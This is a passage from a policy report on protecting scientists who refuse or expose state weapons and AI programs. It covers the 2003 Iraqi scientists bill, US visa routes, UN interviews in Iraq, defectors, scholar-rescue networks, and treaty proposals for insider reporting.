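In return, the scientist had to truthfully disclose everything they knew about any Iraqi program for these weapons and cooperate with every later request for information. They also had to report their whereabouts and activities as the attorney general required. A conviction for any offense punishable by a year or more in prison would violate the terms of their stay.

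Scientists also had to sign away most of their right to contest removal from the United States until they became permanent residents. They could not fight removal by applying for asylum or disputing the officials' facts, but they could still argue that they would face torture, or apply for "withholding of removal", which bars return to a country where a person would probably be persecuted.

The attorney general would decide whom to admit, in coordination with the secretary of state and the director of the CIA. The bill made that decision "unreviewable", so no court could overturn a refusal. The decision on permanent residence, which the attorney general "may" grant to scientists who had kept to the terms, was also unreviewable, and the bill set no deadline for it.

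Scientists had to hand over everything they knew before they had a secure right to stay, which favored the government by leaving them nothing to bargain with. The United States still had an interest in treating them well, since the next defector would hear about it if it didn't. That interest offers real protection, but more to a famous defector than to an obscure technician.

The bill was much more lenient about past conduct than refugee law is. The attorney general could waive the usual grounds for keeping someone out, although people who had taken part in genocide could not become permanent residents. An engineer who had helped make nerve gas could therefore have had a better chance under the bill than by claiming asylum.

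Senator Patrick Leahy, a cosponsor, thought many Iraqi scientists would qualify for asylum or refugee status anyway. He told the Senate that the new Homeland Security Act had cut off money for processing those claims, which made a separate route more urgent (Congressional Record, 2003). He also noted that scientists were insisting on having Iraqi officials present at their interviews with UN inspectors, and that many people suspected the scientists feared execution.

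The Senate had passed an earlier version in 2002, but the House did not act on it. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate passed the new bill without objection on March 20, 2003. Some accounts give March 24, but that is when the House referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee. The bill's last recorded step was referral to an immigration subcommittee, according to LegiList, and it never became law. The United States had attacked Iraq the day before the Senate vote, and within weeks American forces could question the scientists in Baghdad, so there was much less reason to encourage them to leave Iraq.

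### Other American routes for scientists and informants

Congress could let the bill die partly because the government already had ways to admit people it wanted. An administration official told the Los Angeles Times that several legal mechanisms could give Iraqi scientists permanent residence.

| Route | Who can use it | Limit | Duty to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA law of 1949 | Anyone whose admission serves national security or intelligence | 100 people a year, including relatives | None stated |
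| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 | Weapons and high-technology scientists from former Soviet states | 750 in total, later 950, not counting relatives | None |
| S visa, created in 1994 | Informants on crime or terrorism | 250 a year, not counting relatives | Yes |
| Iraqi scientists bill of 2003 (never law) | Insiders from Iraqi weapons programs | 500 in total, not counting relatives | Everything they know |

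The 1949 law is the most powerful of these. If the head of the CIA, the attorney general and the immigration commissioner agree, a person and their immediate family receive permanent residence at once, regardless of other immigration laws, according to the U.S. Code. A scientist admitted this way avoids the uncertain period that the Iraqi bill would have created. While Congress was considering the law, the CIA argued that it was not ordinary immigration law and would apply to only "a very limited number of aliens".

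The limit is tight because it includes relatives. If every scientist brought four relatives, the law would admit only 20 scientists a year, and admitting 500 would take 25 years even if the CIA used no places for anyone else. The Iraqi bill would have removed this constraint.

The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* let scientists from the former Soviet Union immigrate without the usual sponsorship from an American employer if they had expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or "other high technology fields". It also let them qualify as people of exceptional ability without an advanced degree. They did not have to reveal anything in return. The United States benefited simply because they were no longer available to Iran or North Korea.

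A scientist who was tired of weapons work but did not want to betray former colleagues could use the 1992 act (Public Law 102-509), if their own government let them leave. Its wording would probably cover AI researchers too. But Congress originally capped the number of scientists at 750 and limited the special treatment to two four-year periods, the second of which ended in 2006.

The S visa is much closer to the Iraqi bill, which shared several of its conditions, including the waiver of the right to contest removal. The visa lasts at most three years, and a law enforcement agency has to request it. Up to 200 informants on criminal organizations and 50 on terrorist ones can enter each year. But Ester (2007), in *Immigration*, a report for Congress, found that the United States admitted fewer than 100 informants a year between 1995 and 2004, and had admitted no terrorism informants since 1996.

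Informants on S visas can become permanent residents only if their information substantially helped an investigation or helped prevent an attack, whereas the Iraqi bill required only that scientists keep to the terms. The S visa rule can deny permanent residence to an honest informant whose information leads nowhere, and it gives informants a reason to exaggerate. In 2006 the Senate passed a bill that would have opened the S visa to people with critical knowledge of weapons of mass destruction and raised the limit to 1,000 a year, but it did not become law either.

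### UN interviews with Iraqi scientists

The closest international equivalent to this bargain was UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002. It let inspectors interview Iraqi officials and scientists without government observers, inside or outside Iraq, and help them travel abroad with their families. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, held this power for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held it for nuclear work.

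The resolution gave inspectors a right to ask for an interview but did not provide for resettling the people interviewed. In January 2003 the United States promised the UN that it would permanently resettle scientists who provided information, along with some of their relatives. The United States also gave inspectors a list of 80 to 100 key names and pressed them to invite about two dozen people to Cyprus.

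Blix was reluctant. He had said in December that the inspectors would not abduct anyone or serve as "a defection agency", Dawn reported. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that he worried about what would happen to scientists' extended families. The worry was sensible, because inspectors might fly out a scientist's wife and children but could not take the whole extended family. An inspection body that recruits defectors may also lose the host government's cooperation, which it needs to visit laboratories.

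Military.com's *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003) reported in January that Iraq would not let its weapons scientists go abroad for interviews.

By January 28, UNMOVIC had requested 16 private interviews and held none, according to the IAEA (2003). UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* gives the number requested as 13, apparently based on the same statement. One man arrived with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness in the room. Another made the same demand the next day.

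Iraq had by then promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Just before Blix visited Baghdad on February 8, three people who had refused them agreed, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reports that a senior scientist talked to inspectors for about four hours with no Iraqi witness present.

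More people agreed as war came closer. On March 7, Blix told the Security Council that 10 of the 38 people he had asked had accepted his terms, seven of them in the previous week. Inspectors ultimately conducted 14 of the 54 interviews they requested, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

Some interviews failed because the scientist wanted a tape recording. The IAEA reported that a chemical researcher's insistence on one ended a meeting on March 11, the fifth time in two weeks that an interviewee's conditions had prevented a private interview. With a recording, the researcher could have shown what he had said if the security service later accused him of talking, but the service could also have used it to check what he had said.

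The IAEA was more flexible and interviewed 17 people, although only two agreed to talk both privately and without being taped. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the war, the agency still found most of the interviews significantly helpful in understanding Iraq's nuclear capabilities. Its finding of no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program turned out to be right, so even cautious interviews can be useful when inspectors can compare them with documents and site visits.

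No interview appears to have taken place outside Iraq. According to the same inquiry, Blix said on March 7 that he still intended to request some shortly, because it was hard to rule out undue influence inside the country. The IAEA had settled the terms for interviews abroad by the time inspections stopped. The inspectors left on March 18, so nobody learned whether scientists would have talked more freely in Cyprus.

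In June, Blix told the Security Council that the Iraqi regime had cast a shadow over the credibility of all the interviews, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). He was right, but a frightened scientist who denied that Iraq had weapons might have been telling the truth rather than just following the regime's orders. In either case, the scientist had good reason to want a witness.

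After the invasion, scientists admitted withholding information. David Kay, who led the American search for weapons, said in his October 2003 *Statement on the Interim Progress Report* that their admissions had helped uncover equipment and activities that Iraq had hidden from the UN. But searchers never found the stockpiles that Washington had expected. The most important thing many scientists could have told inspectors was that the weapons no longer existed. The American offer was a poor way to learn this, since a scientist who said so could hardly expect officials who were sure of the opposite to call the information "critical and reliable".

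### What informants delivered

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments suspected the program existed but had little idea of its size.

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989. He described Biopreparat's real purpose and its work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow, and their experts began visiting Soviet laboratories in 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He confirmed Pasechnik's account and added a great deal about anthrax and smallpox production. President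 Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the program had existed.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best case for trading refuge for information. Two senior insiders gave broadly matching accounts, visits to the laboratories supported them, and the government responsible eventually confirmed the main point. But other experts doubted some of the later claims that one of the insiders, Ken Alibek, made about combining smallpox with other viruses. An informant can be less reliable about work he heard of from others than about work he managed.

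Defectors mattered in Iraq too. Squassoni (2003) told Congress in *Iraq* that after the first few years of inspections in the 1990s, most breakthroughs came from, or were helped by, defectors or tips from governments. The most important defector was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industry. He fled to Jordan in 1995 and revealed a great deal about past programs. He also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but this claim received far less attention. The regime lured him back the next year and had him killed.

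Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's secret program to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, came forward only after the 2003 invasion. In 1991 he had buried centrifuge parts and designs in his garden in Baghdad. He handed them to the Americans and told them that the program had not restarted, which undermined one of the main arguments for the war. American soldiers briefly detained him while he was trying to arrange protection for his family, but the United States took the family in later that year.

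The most damaging informant was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in truck-mounted laboratories. The Germans passed summaries to the Americans, who code-named him Curveball but could not question him properly themselves. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on his story when he argued the case against Iraq at the Security Council on February 5, 2003.

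The mobile laboratories Curveball described did not exist. Arms Control Today noted that UN inspectors had looked for such vehicles before the war and found none. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Curveball had made the story up, and he admitted it publicly in 2011. He said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. Investigators suspected that he had also wanted to secure his place in Germany.

Curveball's motive matters less than the lack of checks on his account. The two Soviet scientists' accounts could be compared with each other and with their laboratories. Curveball's rested mostly on his own word, and officials who already believed the weapons existed treated details from weaker sources as confirmation. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* explains that inspectors tried to corroborate what they received with independent sources, and warns that a single mistranslation in an interview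 could come to be accepted as fact.

A public offer of refuge makes checking harder because it attracts people who know little. Suppose a tenth of Iraq's 18,000 weapons workers had applied for Biden's visa. If about 500 of the 18,000 knew something important, the 1,800 applicants would have included about 50 of them. Now suppose interviewers recognized all 50 but also believed a tenth of the other 1,750. They would have accepted 225 people, of whom 175, or 78 percent, had nothing important to offer. Most of these would not have lied as much as Curveball did, but all would have had a reason to exaggerate the importance of their jobs.

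Michael Levi has proposed rules on who should have to prove a defector's claim. Another remedy is to decide on refuge before asking for secrets. If officials protected scientists because they were in danger, regardless of what they knew, the scientists would have less to gain by inventing information and could admit ignorance without risking their refuge. Some might still invent it, since informants may also want money, importance or a war.

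### Scientists who refuse but will not inform

A scientist whose only act was to refuse gains nothing from this exchange. Omid Kokabee would have failed the first two conditions of an Iranian version of Biden's bill. By his own account he had turned down every military offer, so he had never worked in a weapons program and had little critical information about one. People who fear a weapons program should want scientists to refuse early, but doing so would have left him with no value as an informant.

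Someone who leaves a program after several years has information to trade but may not want to trade it. An engineer can object to building a targeting system and still think it wrong to reveal its weaknesses to a foreign army. Colleagues who stayed might die as a result. A pacifist may see little difference between helping one military and helping its rival. The duty to disclose everything means these people cannot get refuge by describing only the abuses.

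Public offers to informants may make quiet refusal more dangerous. Once a foreign government announces that it will reward scientists who talk, a security service has more reason to suspect anyone who resigns and applies for a passport. Iran charged Kokabee with cooperating with a hostile government, although he said he had only declined work.

Scientists who exposed a program would have fared better under Biden's bill, which rewarded disclosure to the US government. But someone who had given everything to a newspaper would still have had to convince American officials that they had more to offer, or that rewarding them served the national interest. A scientist who exposed an abusive program run by an American ally would have been in a weak position, and the attorney general could have turned them away without giving a reason that any court could examine.

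Beri and Baker want foreign AI whistleblowers to receive S visas, which the United States gives to informants. They point out that useful informants might work anywhere in the industry, including in Taiwan's chip factories, and that such visas could help uncover violations of American export controls. The existing visa would suit these cases fairly well when the violation is a crime. For example, an engineer who could expose a ring smuggling advanced chips would have information about a criminal enterprise, and a law enforcement agency would have a reason to request the visa.

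An engineer from a foreign defense ministry would be much harder to admit under existing visa rules. A state AI program is not normally a criminal organization under American law, even if it selects civilians for detention, and American prosecutors may have no case to bring. Congress would have to create a new visa category, as the Senate tried to do for weapons informants in 2006. That visa would still go to people with information. A colleague who had only resigned would need something closer to the 1992 act, which based eligibility on scientists' skills and did not require them to reveal secrets.

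## How scholar-rescue networks work and whom they miss

Scholar-rescue networks find threatened academics temporary paid positions at universities abroad. They don't ask for secrets in return, so they can help someone who refused to work on a state AI program and doesn't want to inform on former colleagues. But they ask for proof of an academic career, which a professor can usually supply and an engineer from a defense contractor often can't.

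Three of the main networks are nonprofits: Scholars at Risk (SAR) and the Scholar Rescue Fund of the Institute of International Education (IIE), both in New York, and the Council for At-Risk Academics (Cara) in London. The Collège de France runs a public program called PAUSE, and Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation runs the Philipp Schwartz Initiative. Together, the five place a few hundred people a year.

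### Origins in 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jews and political opponents from public jobs, including university posts. Within weeks, William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, and other British academics founded the Academic Assistance Council, now called Cara, according to Cara's *Annual Report 2023–24*. They wanted to "prevent the waste of exceptional abilities exceptionally trained", according to a founding statement quoted in Cara's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). About 2,500 refugee scholars had registered with the organization by the end of the war, although registering didn't guarantee a grant or a job.

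Americans set up the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars the same year, and later changed "German" in its name to "Foreign". IIE's director, Stephen Duggan, was its secretary. About 6,000 people asked the committee for help, and it supported 335. It paid its grants to universities, so a refugee first needed a university that wanted them. It turned down most people under 30 because it didn't want refugees competing with young Americans for scarce jobs during the Depression.

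In *Well Worth Saving* (2019), journalism professor Laurel Leff found that American universities chose refugee scholars largely by reputation and connections, and preferred people in mid-career. They were wary of women, of left-wing politics and of anyone who seemed too Jewish. The danger a scholar faced counted for little. Leonore Brecher, a biologist in Vienna who studied the coloring of butterfly pupae, had published extensively but had never held a permanent post. No American university took her, and the Nazis murdered her in 1942. Tight budgets help explain why universities hired so few refugees in those years, but not why they picked the ones they did.

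American immigration law made the problem worse by exempting professors from the national quotas only if they had taught for the previous two years and had a teaching job waiting. That shut out researchers who had never taught, and eventually many whom the Nazis had stopped from teaching.

Professional contacts also affected who got away. In *Persecution and Escape* (2024), the economists Sascha Becker, Volker Lindenthal, Sharun Mukand and Fabian Waldinger studied Jewish academics whom the Nazis dismissed. The 1933 dismissal law temporarily spared some of them, such as veterans of the First World War, so the date of dismissal was often unrelated to how employable someone was abroad. The economists used these differences in timing to isolate the effect of contacts. Academics with more ties to colleagues who emigrated in 1933 or 1934 were more likely to emigrate. These professional ties mattered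 more than ties within the local Jewish community, and recent professional ties helped more than old ones.

That result is discouraging for people in secret programs. An AI researcher who publishes openly may have co-authors in several countries, but after ten years in a classified laboratory, a researcher's professional contacts are mostly colleagues there, who are no safer.

### From application to arrival

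Applicants to Scholars at Risk (SAR) start with a short online questionnaire. According to the rejection messages in SAR's *Application for Assistance*, the network can't place people who lack an advanced degree or a valid passport, or who can't leave their country. It also looks for recent full-time academic employment and less than five years spent abroad. The IIE Scholar Rescue Fund typically limits time abroad to two years and excludes anyone who wants to continue studying, according to its *Eligibility Criteria*. These rules would have kept both networks from helping Omid Kokabee, who was a graduate student.

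The staff then check the applicant's academic record and the threat. Cara's *FAQs* list the evidence it wants, including university payslips or a contract, three referees and a detailed statement of the danger. SAR asks for a similar statement of one to three pages. The Illinois Scholars at Risk Program explains that SAR's staff look for news articles, police reports, court papers or letters of dismissal that support the statement. They also compare the story with earlier cases from the same country. If documents are scarce, they consult regional experts or a lawyer who knows the case. They reject anyone whose risk they can't verify.

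IIE checks two academic references and two references about the threat. It may also consult independent experts, but it doesn't reveal an applicant's identity without permission, according to the IIE Scholar Rescue Fund's *Instructions and Application*. This confidentiality matters to applicants whose governments don't yet know they want to leave.

SAR then looks for a host university among its 665 members, and the host normally pays for the position. Scholars at Risk's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists more than 580 applicants and at least 164 positions for the year. Hosts and partners contributed almost $7 million for these positions, or about $43,000 each. The applicant and position totals suggest that a little over a quarter of applicants get a place, though some of those placed probably applied in an earlier year.

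PAUSE instead requires the host institution to apply. For the programme's third call of 2026, Université Paris Nanterre's *[Appel à candidature] Programme PAUSE (Collège de France)* (2026) set a September 10 deadline for laboratories to propose someone to the university's own committee. They then had two more weeks to assemble the full file for anyone the committee chose. The Philipp Schwartz Initiative also takes applications from German hosts, and an outside body has to vouch for the threat to the scholar. Cara writes letters for this purpose, but only when the German university requests one. A scholar with no contacts in France or Germany can ask for help finding a host, but one with a former co-author there has an advantage, much as in 1933.

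The programs differ in what they require and provide:

| Program | Academic standing | Length | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars at Risk | Advanced degree and recent full-time academic job | Usually six months to two years | Host pays, on average about $43,000 in 2024 |
| IIE Scholar Rescue Fund | Professor, researcher or public intellectual | One year, usually renewable once | $30,000 a year, often with more from the host |
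| Cara | Six months in a paid academic post, plus a master's degree or one publication | One to two years, or about three for a PhD | Living and relocation costs |
| PAUSE | Proof of a teaching or research post | Usually one year, sometimes renewed | About €32,000 per person in 2025, plus the host's share |
| Philipp Schwartz Initiative | Doctorate | Two years, with a possible extension | Monthly fellowship and a lump sum for the host |

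IIE raised its award from $25,000 this year, according to its *Now In Its 24th Year, Scholar Rescue Fund Surpasses 2,000th Fellowship* (2026). The fund began in 2002 and had awarded 2,003 fellowships, including renewals, by April. In 2025, 30 percent of its fellows went to universities in their home regions, where living costs are often lower and returning home is easier. But a neighboring country may be too close for someone hiding from a security service.

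Demand has grown much faster than places. Inquiries to Cara have risen by 400 percent since 2020, according to its *Strategy overview* (2026), but Cara plans to support only 120 to 150 academics in its fellowship program by the end of 2026. It supported more than 220 during 2024, 49 of them new. PAUSE received over 100 applications in its last round of 2025 but had enough money for only 15 people, according to its *Appel à la solidarité* (2025).

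A scholar with a host still needs a visa and a way out. Cara had only one visa refusal between 2018 and 2024, but it doesn't evacuate anyone, so its applicants need their own legal means of leaving. PAUSE's *Note d'information complémentaire* (2025) reports that in September 2025, 25 people whom France had already selected were stuck in Gaza, with jobs and housing waiting for them, because France had suspended evacuations in August. An Israeli bombing had killed another person selected, the architect Ahmed Shamia, that spring.

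Cara is planning "virtual fellowships" for academics who can't leave, starting with Palestinians. Matt Foster, Cara's chief executive, told Felix that a British university email address "unlocks all the resources" of the university (*The at-risk researchers now working at Imperial*, 2026). This access could help a dismissed researcher continue their career. But if the security service already suspects an engineer of disloyalty, it might treat an account at a foreign university as proof.

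### When the money ends

Rescue programs are designed for temporary emergencies. Cara hopes its fellows will go home and help rebuild their countries, and IIE supports scholars for at most two years. Four Cara fellows returned home safely in 2024. Another 18 who couldn't return obtained Global Talent visas. These British visas are for people with strong records in research and some other fields, and can lead to permanent residence.

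A scientist who defied a state program may be unable to go home while the same government is in power, so a two-year post postpones the problem. Switching networks may not help much, because IIE normally won't take people who have already had two years on a comparable program. When the post ends, the scientist needs an ordinary academic job, a work visa or refugee status.

Most Cara fellows stay in academia, according to Foster, some by moving to another European rescue program. The best figures on what happens later come from Canada, which has no national program. *Safe Havens and Knowledge Networks in Canada* (Graham, 2026) reports that 62 percent of the SAR alumni surveyed there were employed, and that 82 percent of those worked at least part-time in academia. So about half of the respondents had some academic work, perhaps much of it on short contracts, since Graham finds that most displaced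 scholars depend on temporary fellowships or contract teaching. Many can't apply for research grants because they don't meet the residence or employment rules. People who are doing badly may also be less likely to answer a survey.

Canada has since closed one route by which a displaced scholar might have stayed. Its Economic Mobility Pathways Pilot admitted refugees as skilled workers, and the government had planned to make it permanent but ended it on December 31, 2025. In the United States, Russian scholars have lobbied for visa changes so they won't have to go home, where contact with a group the Russian government calls "undesirable" can lead to prosecution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Russian Scholars Press US for Visa Changes to Avoid Going Home* (2024).

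EURAXESS Bulgaria reports that SAR's 2025 survey of more than 300 scholars and practitioners recommended longer placements. With a fixed budget, lengthening placements means funding fewer scholars.

### Whether an AI engineer would qualify

These networks were built for people like a computer science professor who loses her post after turning down a military grant. Of the 149 recent placements that SAR lists by subject, 55 (37 percent) were in mathematics and information sciences or in physical and life sciences, and eight were in computer science. About half of the 25 IIE fellows whom Canada hosted over five years worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

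None of the 149 came from China, though SAR's student volunteers campaign for scholars imprisoned there. Chinese academics may be unable to leave, afraid to apply or able to find jobs abroad without help, and one year's list can't show which. The list does show that SAR's recent experience is mostly with scholars from Afghanistan, Ukraine, Sudan and other countries with wars or collapsing universities, rather than countries with the most advanced state AI programs.

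An engineer at a private company would have a harder time. SAR wants recent full-time academic employment, although it also considers people who lost that employment because they were in danger, according to Grantable's *SAR Placement Fellowship Program*. Somebody who left a university ten years ago for a surveillance company would probably not get past the questionnaire. As of November 2025, the network also had very few openings in engineering or military studies, even for eligible applicants, according to the same listing.

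A scientist from a government laboratory might do better with Cara, which counts research posts at a university "or equivalent" and accepts a master's degree instead of publications. A state research institute could plausibly count as equivalent. But Cara asks for at least two academic references. People who know the scientist's recent work may be unable to describe it without breaking the law, and a former thesis supervisor can speak only about work from years ago.

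PAUSE has less flexible requirements. Applicants to Université Paris Cité (2023) had to prove that they were teachers. According to its *PAUSE programme* page, Université Paris Nanterre asks for a list of publications and proof that the applicant was a researcher in their home country. A scientist whose papers are all classified would have no publications to list.

The individual universities have more discretion. Harvard Scholars at Risk can treat writers, thinkers and "independent intellectuals" as scholars even if they have no academic post. The Illinois program is open to practitioners and activists, which could include engineers, if they hold an advanced degree and a permanent faculty member nominates them. IIE's category of "public intellectuals" might suit an engineer who has exposed a program and written about it since, but not one who refused quietly.

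The rules on danger are less strict than those on careers. SAR looks for a third party's infringement of a recognized human right, and applicants don't have to tie it to one of the Refugee Convention's five grounds. Harvard counts punishment for a scholar's work or for exercising fundamental rights. PAUSE accepts political engagement, and Foster says Cara treats persecution and war alike. An engineer threatened by police for leaving a military project could cite the UN committee's view that scientific freedom includes the right to withdraw for reasons of conscience. None of these programs requires the threat to be an attack on academic freedom in the narrow sense, meaning punishment for teaching or publishing.

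Proof is the bigger obstacle for scientists who refuse to work on state AI programs. Scholars at Risk (SAR) can't call a manager to confirm a threat made in a private conversation. Its staff compare each story with others from the same country, which works well for Afghan academics but poorly for the first person to leave a secret laboratory.

Refusing military service need not stop an academic from finding work abroad. Physics Today's *Displaced scientists strive to restart professional lives in new lands* describes a Syrian who had studied groundwater pollution. He deserted from the army in 2013, hid for more than two years, had smugglers take him to Turkey and became a postdoctoral researcher in Germany. His desertion put him in danger, but he had an ordinary scientific career to resume after he left Syria.

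Scientists who have worked on military AI might also have trouble passing security checks. Britain requires many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects to get clearance under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which is meant to stop the spread of knowledge useful for weapons. Only one Cara applicant failed in 2024, the first for several years, but presumably few Cara fellows have come from weapons laboratories. The US State Department vets IIE fellows funded by the American government but not those funded privately, and France's interior ministry helps choose PAUSE's scholars. These checks are reasonable, since a hostile state could send a spy posing as a threatened scholar, but they also let a host government turn away someone who exposed an ally's program.

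A foreign university can't guarantee safety either. Foster calls governments' repression beyond their own borders "a big, growing theme". Cara tells applicants about the risk and asks for their consent before placing them.

Much of this could change without new laws. A network could treat work in a company or government laboratory as equivalent to a university post, and replace the publication list with a confidential interview by two AI researchers. Supporting 20 such people for two years at IIE's rate would cost $1.2 million, not counting the hosts' contributions. The networks would have to raise that money separately.

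### European fellowships and the French bill

SAFE, the European Union's pilot program for researchers at risk, accepts some people other programs miss. The European Parliament proposed it, and it runs from September 2024 to September 2027, according to On the Move (2025). SAFE's *Call for Fellowship Applications* (2024) does not require applicants to have an academic job. They need either a doctorate and no more than eight years of research experience since earning it, or a doctoral project they began within the past five years. Qualifying threats include surveillance and censorship as well as persecution. A young engineer who went straight from a PhD to a defense company could therefore apply if a European university agreed to host them, but a 45-year-old chief designer would have too much research experience to qualify.

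SAFE is also generous. Each month, a postdoctoral fellow with a family gets €6,340 before tax and the host gets €1,650, so a two-year fellowship costs about €192,000. That is consistent with the budget: the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *New EU-funded project will support researchers at risk* (2024) announced €12 million for 60 fellowships. For the cost of one such fellowship, IIE could pay its share of about three two-year fellowships.

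SAFE chose 56 of 359 applicants, or about one in six, according to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *SAFE project to award 56 fellowships to researchers at risk* (2025). Of these, 29 were already living in the EU, according to UKRO's *SAFE project to award 56 fellowships to researchers at risk*, and for them the fellowship was a way to rebuild a career. Only 27 places went to people applying from outside the EU. Each European institution could propose just one candidate, so a university with both a threatened historian and a threatened engineer had to choose between them.

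A fellowship doesn't give a researcher the right to stay in the host country. In April 2025 François Hollande, the former French president and then a member of the National Assembly, introduced a bill to create an immigration status of "scientific refugee" for researchers whose academic freedom was under threat. He had American scientists in mind as well as those fleeing dictatorships. The Assembly sent the bill to committee, and it had not become law by the end of the year.

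The idea deserves another attempt because a legal status would outlast a two-year grant. But a status based on academic freedom would protect a sociologist more reliably than a software engineer. To cover people who refuse state AI work, the law would have to define researchers by what they do rather than by their employer, and count withdrawing from a project as an exercise of scientific freedom. UNESCO's 2017 Recommendation does both, so French legislators could borrow its wording.

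UNESCO has a program on the freedom and safety of scientists, which encourages governments to follow the Recommendation and to keep better track of attacks on researchers. The program doesn't issue visas or arrange placements. Its main use to an individual scientist is probably that a rescue network or an asylum officer could cite what it publishes about a country.

### Recruiting scientists who have lost funding

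Hollande's bill came as the Trump administration was cutting American research budgets, and European governments saw a chance to hire researchers. On May 5, 2025, France launched Choose France for Science, with €100 million to attract "world-class scientists" (Campus France, 2026). Of the first 33 people it selected, 29 came from institutions in the United States (French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, 2025). The European Commission promised €500 million for a similar campaign.

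Losing a grant is a misfortune but not persecution, and most of these scientists could have stayed at home safely. Politicians often describe both them and persecuted scientists as researchers seeking refuge. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Choose France for Science* (2026) page also blurs the distinction by inviting both researchers who can't continue a scientific career where they live and established scientists with promising projects.

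The confusion matters because the two kinds of program can compete for money. In September 2025 PAUSE reported that the same ministry was freezing funds, which threatened a subsidy the program had been promised that summer. PAUSE had spent €3 million that year on 93 scientists and artists, most from Gaza, and wanted an annual budget of €8 million. According to a later budget amendment in the Assemblée nationale (2025), the extra money still hadn't arrived. Ministers couldn't simply have moved the €100 million for recruitment, because it came from a long-term investment plan and covers research costs as well as people, but France still found it easier to pay for scientists it wanted than for those in the most danger.

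Recruitment may nonetheless be the better route for many AI researchers who refuse. Choose France for Science had selected 46 of 119 applicants by January 2026, a much higher rate than SAFE's, and a recruiter has no reason to ask for a police report. Someone with Alex Turner's publications could apply without claiming to be in danger. A Chinese or Iranian researcher with a strong record could do the same, and would look less disloyal applying for a job than asking for rescue. But an engineer whose best work is secret has little to show a recruiter, and would again need someone abroad to vouch for them.

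## Proposals to write protection for insiders into treaties

Governments that give scientists visas and universities that give them jobs can stop doing so whenever they like. A treaty could make this protection an obligation. Lawyers and physicists have drafted such clauses since the 1950s, and AI researchers have recently taken them up. Most of the drafters wanted to catch governments that cheat, and they included protection so that insiders would not be too afraid to report violations.

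Societal verification, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat called it, means checking that states obey a treaty by relying on reports from citizens and insiders as well as on inspectors and satellites. An engineer who works in a building knows what it is for, which a satellite photograph of the roof may not show.

### Inspection by the people

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, set out the idea in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. Later supporters called it "inspection by the people". The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included it in their proposed revision of the UN Charter. Under their proposal, anyone who knew of a violation of the disarmament rules would have to tell a UN inspection service, and no nation could punish them for it. The General Assembly would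 set rules for rewarding informants and granting them and their families asylum.

Lewis Bohn, an arms control analyst, wanted every government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors. Szilard suggested in 1961 that the accused government should pay the informant $1 million, tax-free, and get the money back if the information proved wrong. The refund would discourage made-up reports, but the plan relies on a government to pay someone it probably regards as a traitor.

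Interest faded during the Cold War, as Americans worried about spying and the big powers developed spy planes and satellites that they controlled themselves. Rotblat revived the idea in the early 1990s. He had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and left in 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building one. He refused to continue the work but kept the project's secrets.

Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, argued that inspections that are 90 to 95 percent effective are good enough for most weapons but not for a ban on nuclear ones, because a country that hid a few bombs could blackmail everyone else. He wanted every country that joined the ban to make reporting violations a right and a civic duty under its national law. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

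How well this works depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* insiders reports is then:

1 − 0.99^n

If each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is about 87 percent with 200 insiders but only 5 percent with five. If protection raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance with five insiders would rise to 23 percent. The true figures would be lower because the same security service frightens all the insiders, so their decisions aren't independent. Protection would still matter most where there are few insiders.

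Rotblat expected reporting to work especially well for nuclear weapons because building them requires many specialists and complex facilities. Reporting is less promising for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons work, because its only inputs with much physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips.

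There is little evidence that people would report their own government. Rotblat cites a 1958 poll in six democracies, in which at least half of respondents said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Among scientists and engineers, who made up only about 1.5 percent of the sample, 84 percent said they would, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. Respondents took no risk by answering, whereas the Israeli nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu, whom Rotblat defended, was in prison when Rotblat's chapter appeared.

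Rotblat accepted that reporting would work less well under dictatorships. He hoped that almost every country would join, so that a government like Saddam Hussein's would have to either admit international monitoring offices or face sanctions. He also worried about hoaxes, and suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking informants' good faith and punishing deliberate lies. But ignoring anonymous reports would also turn away insiders who can't yet leave the country.

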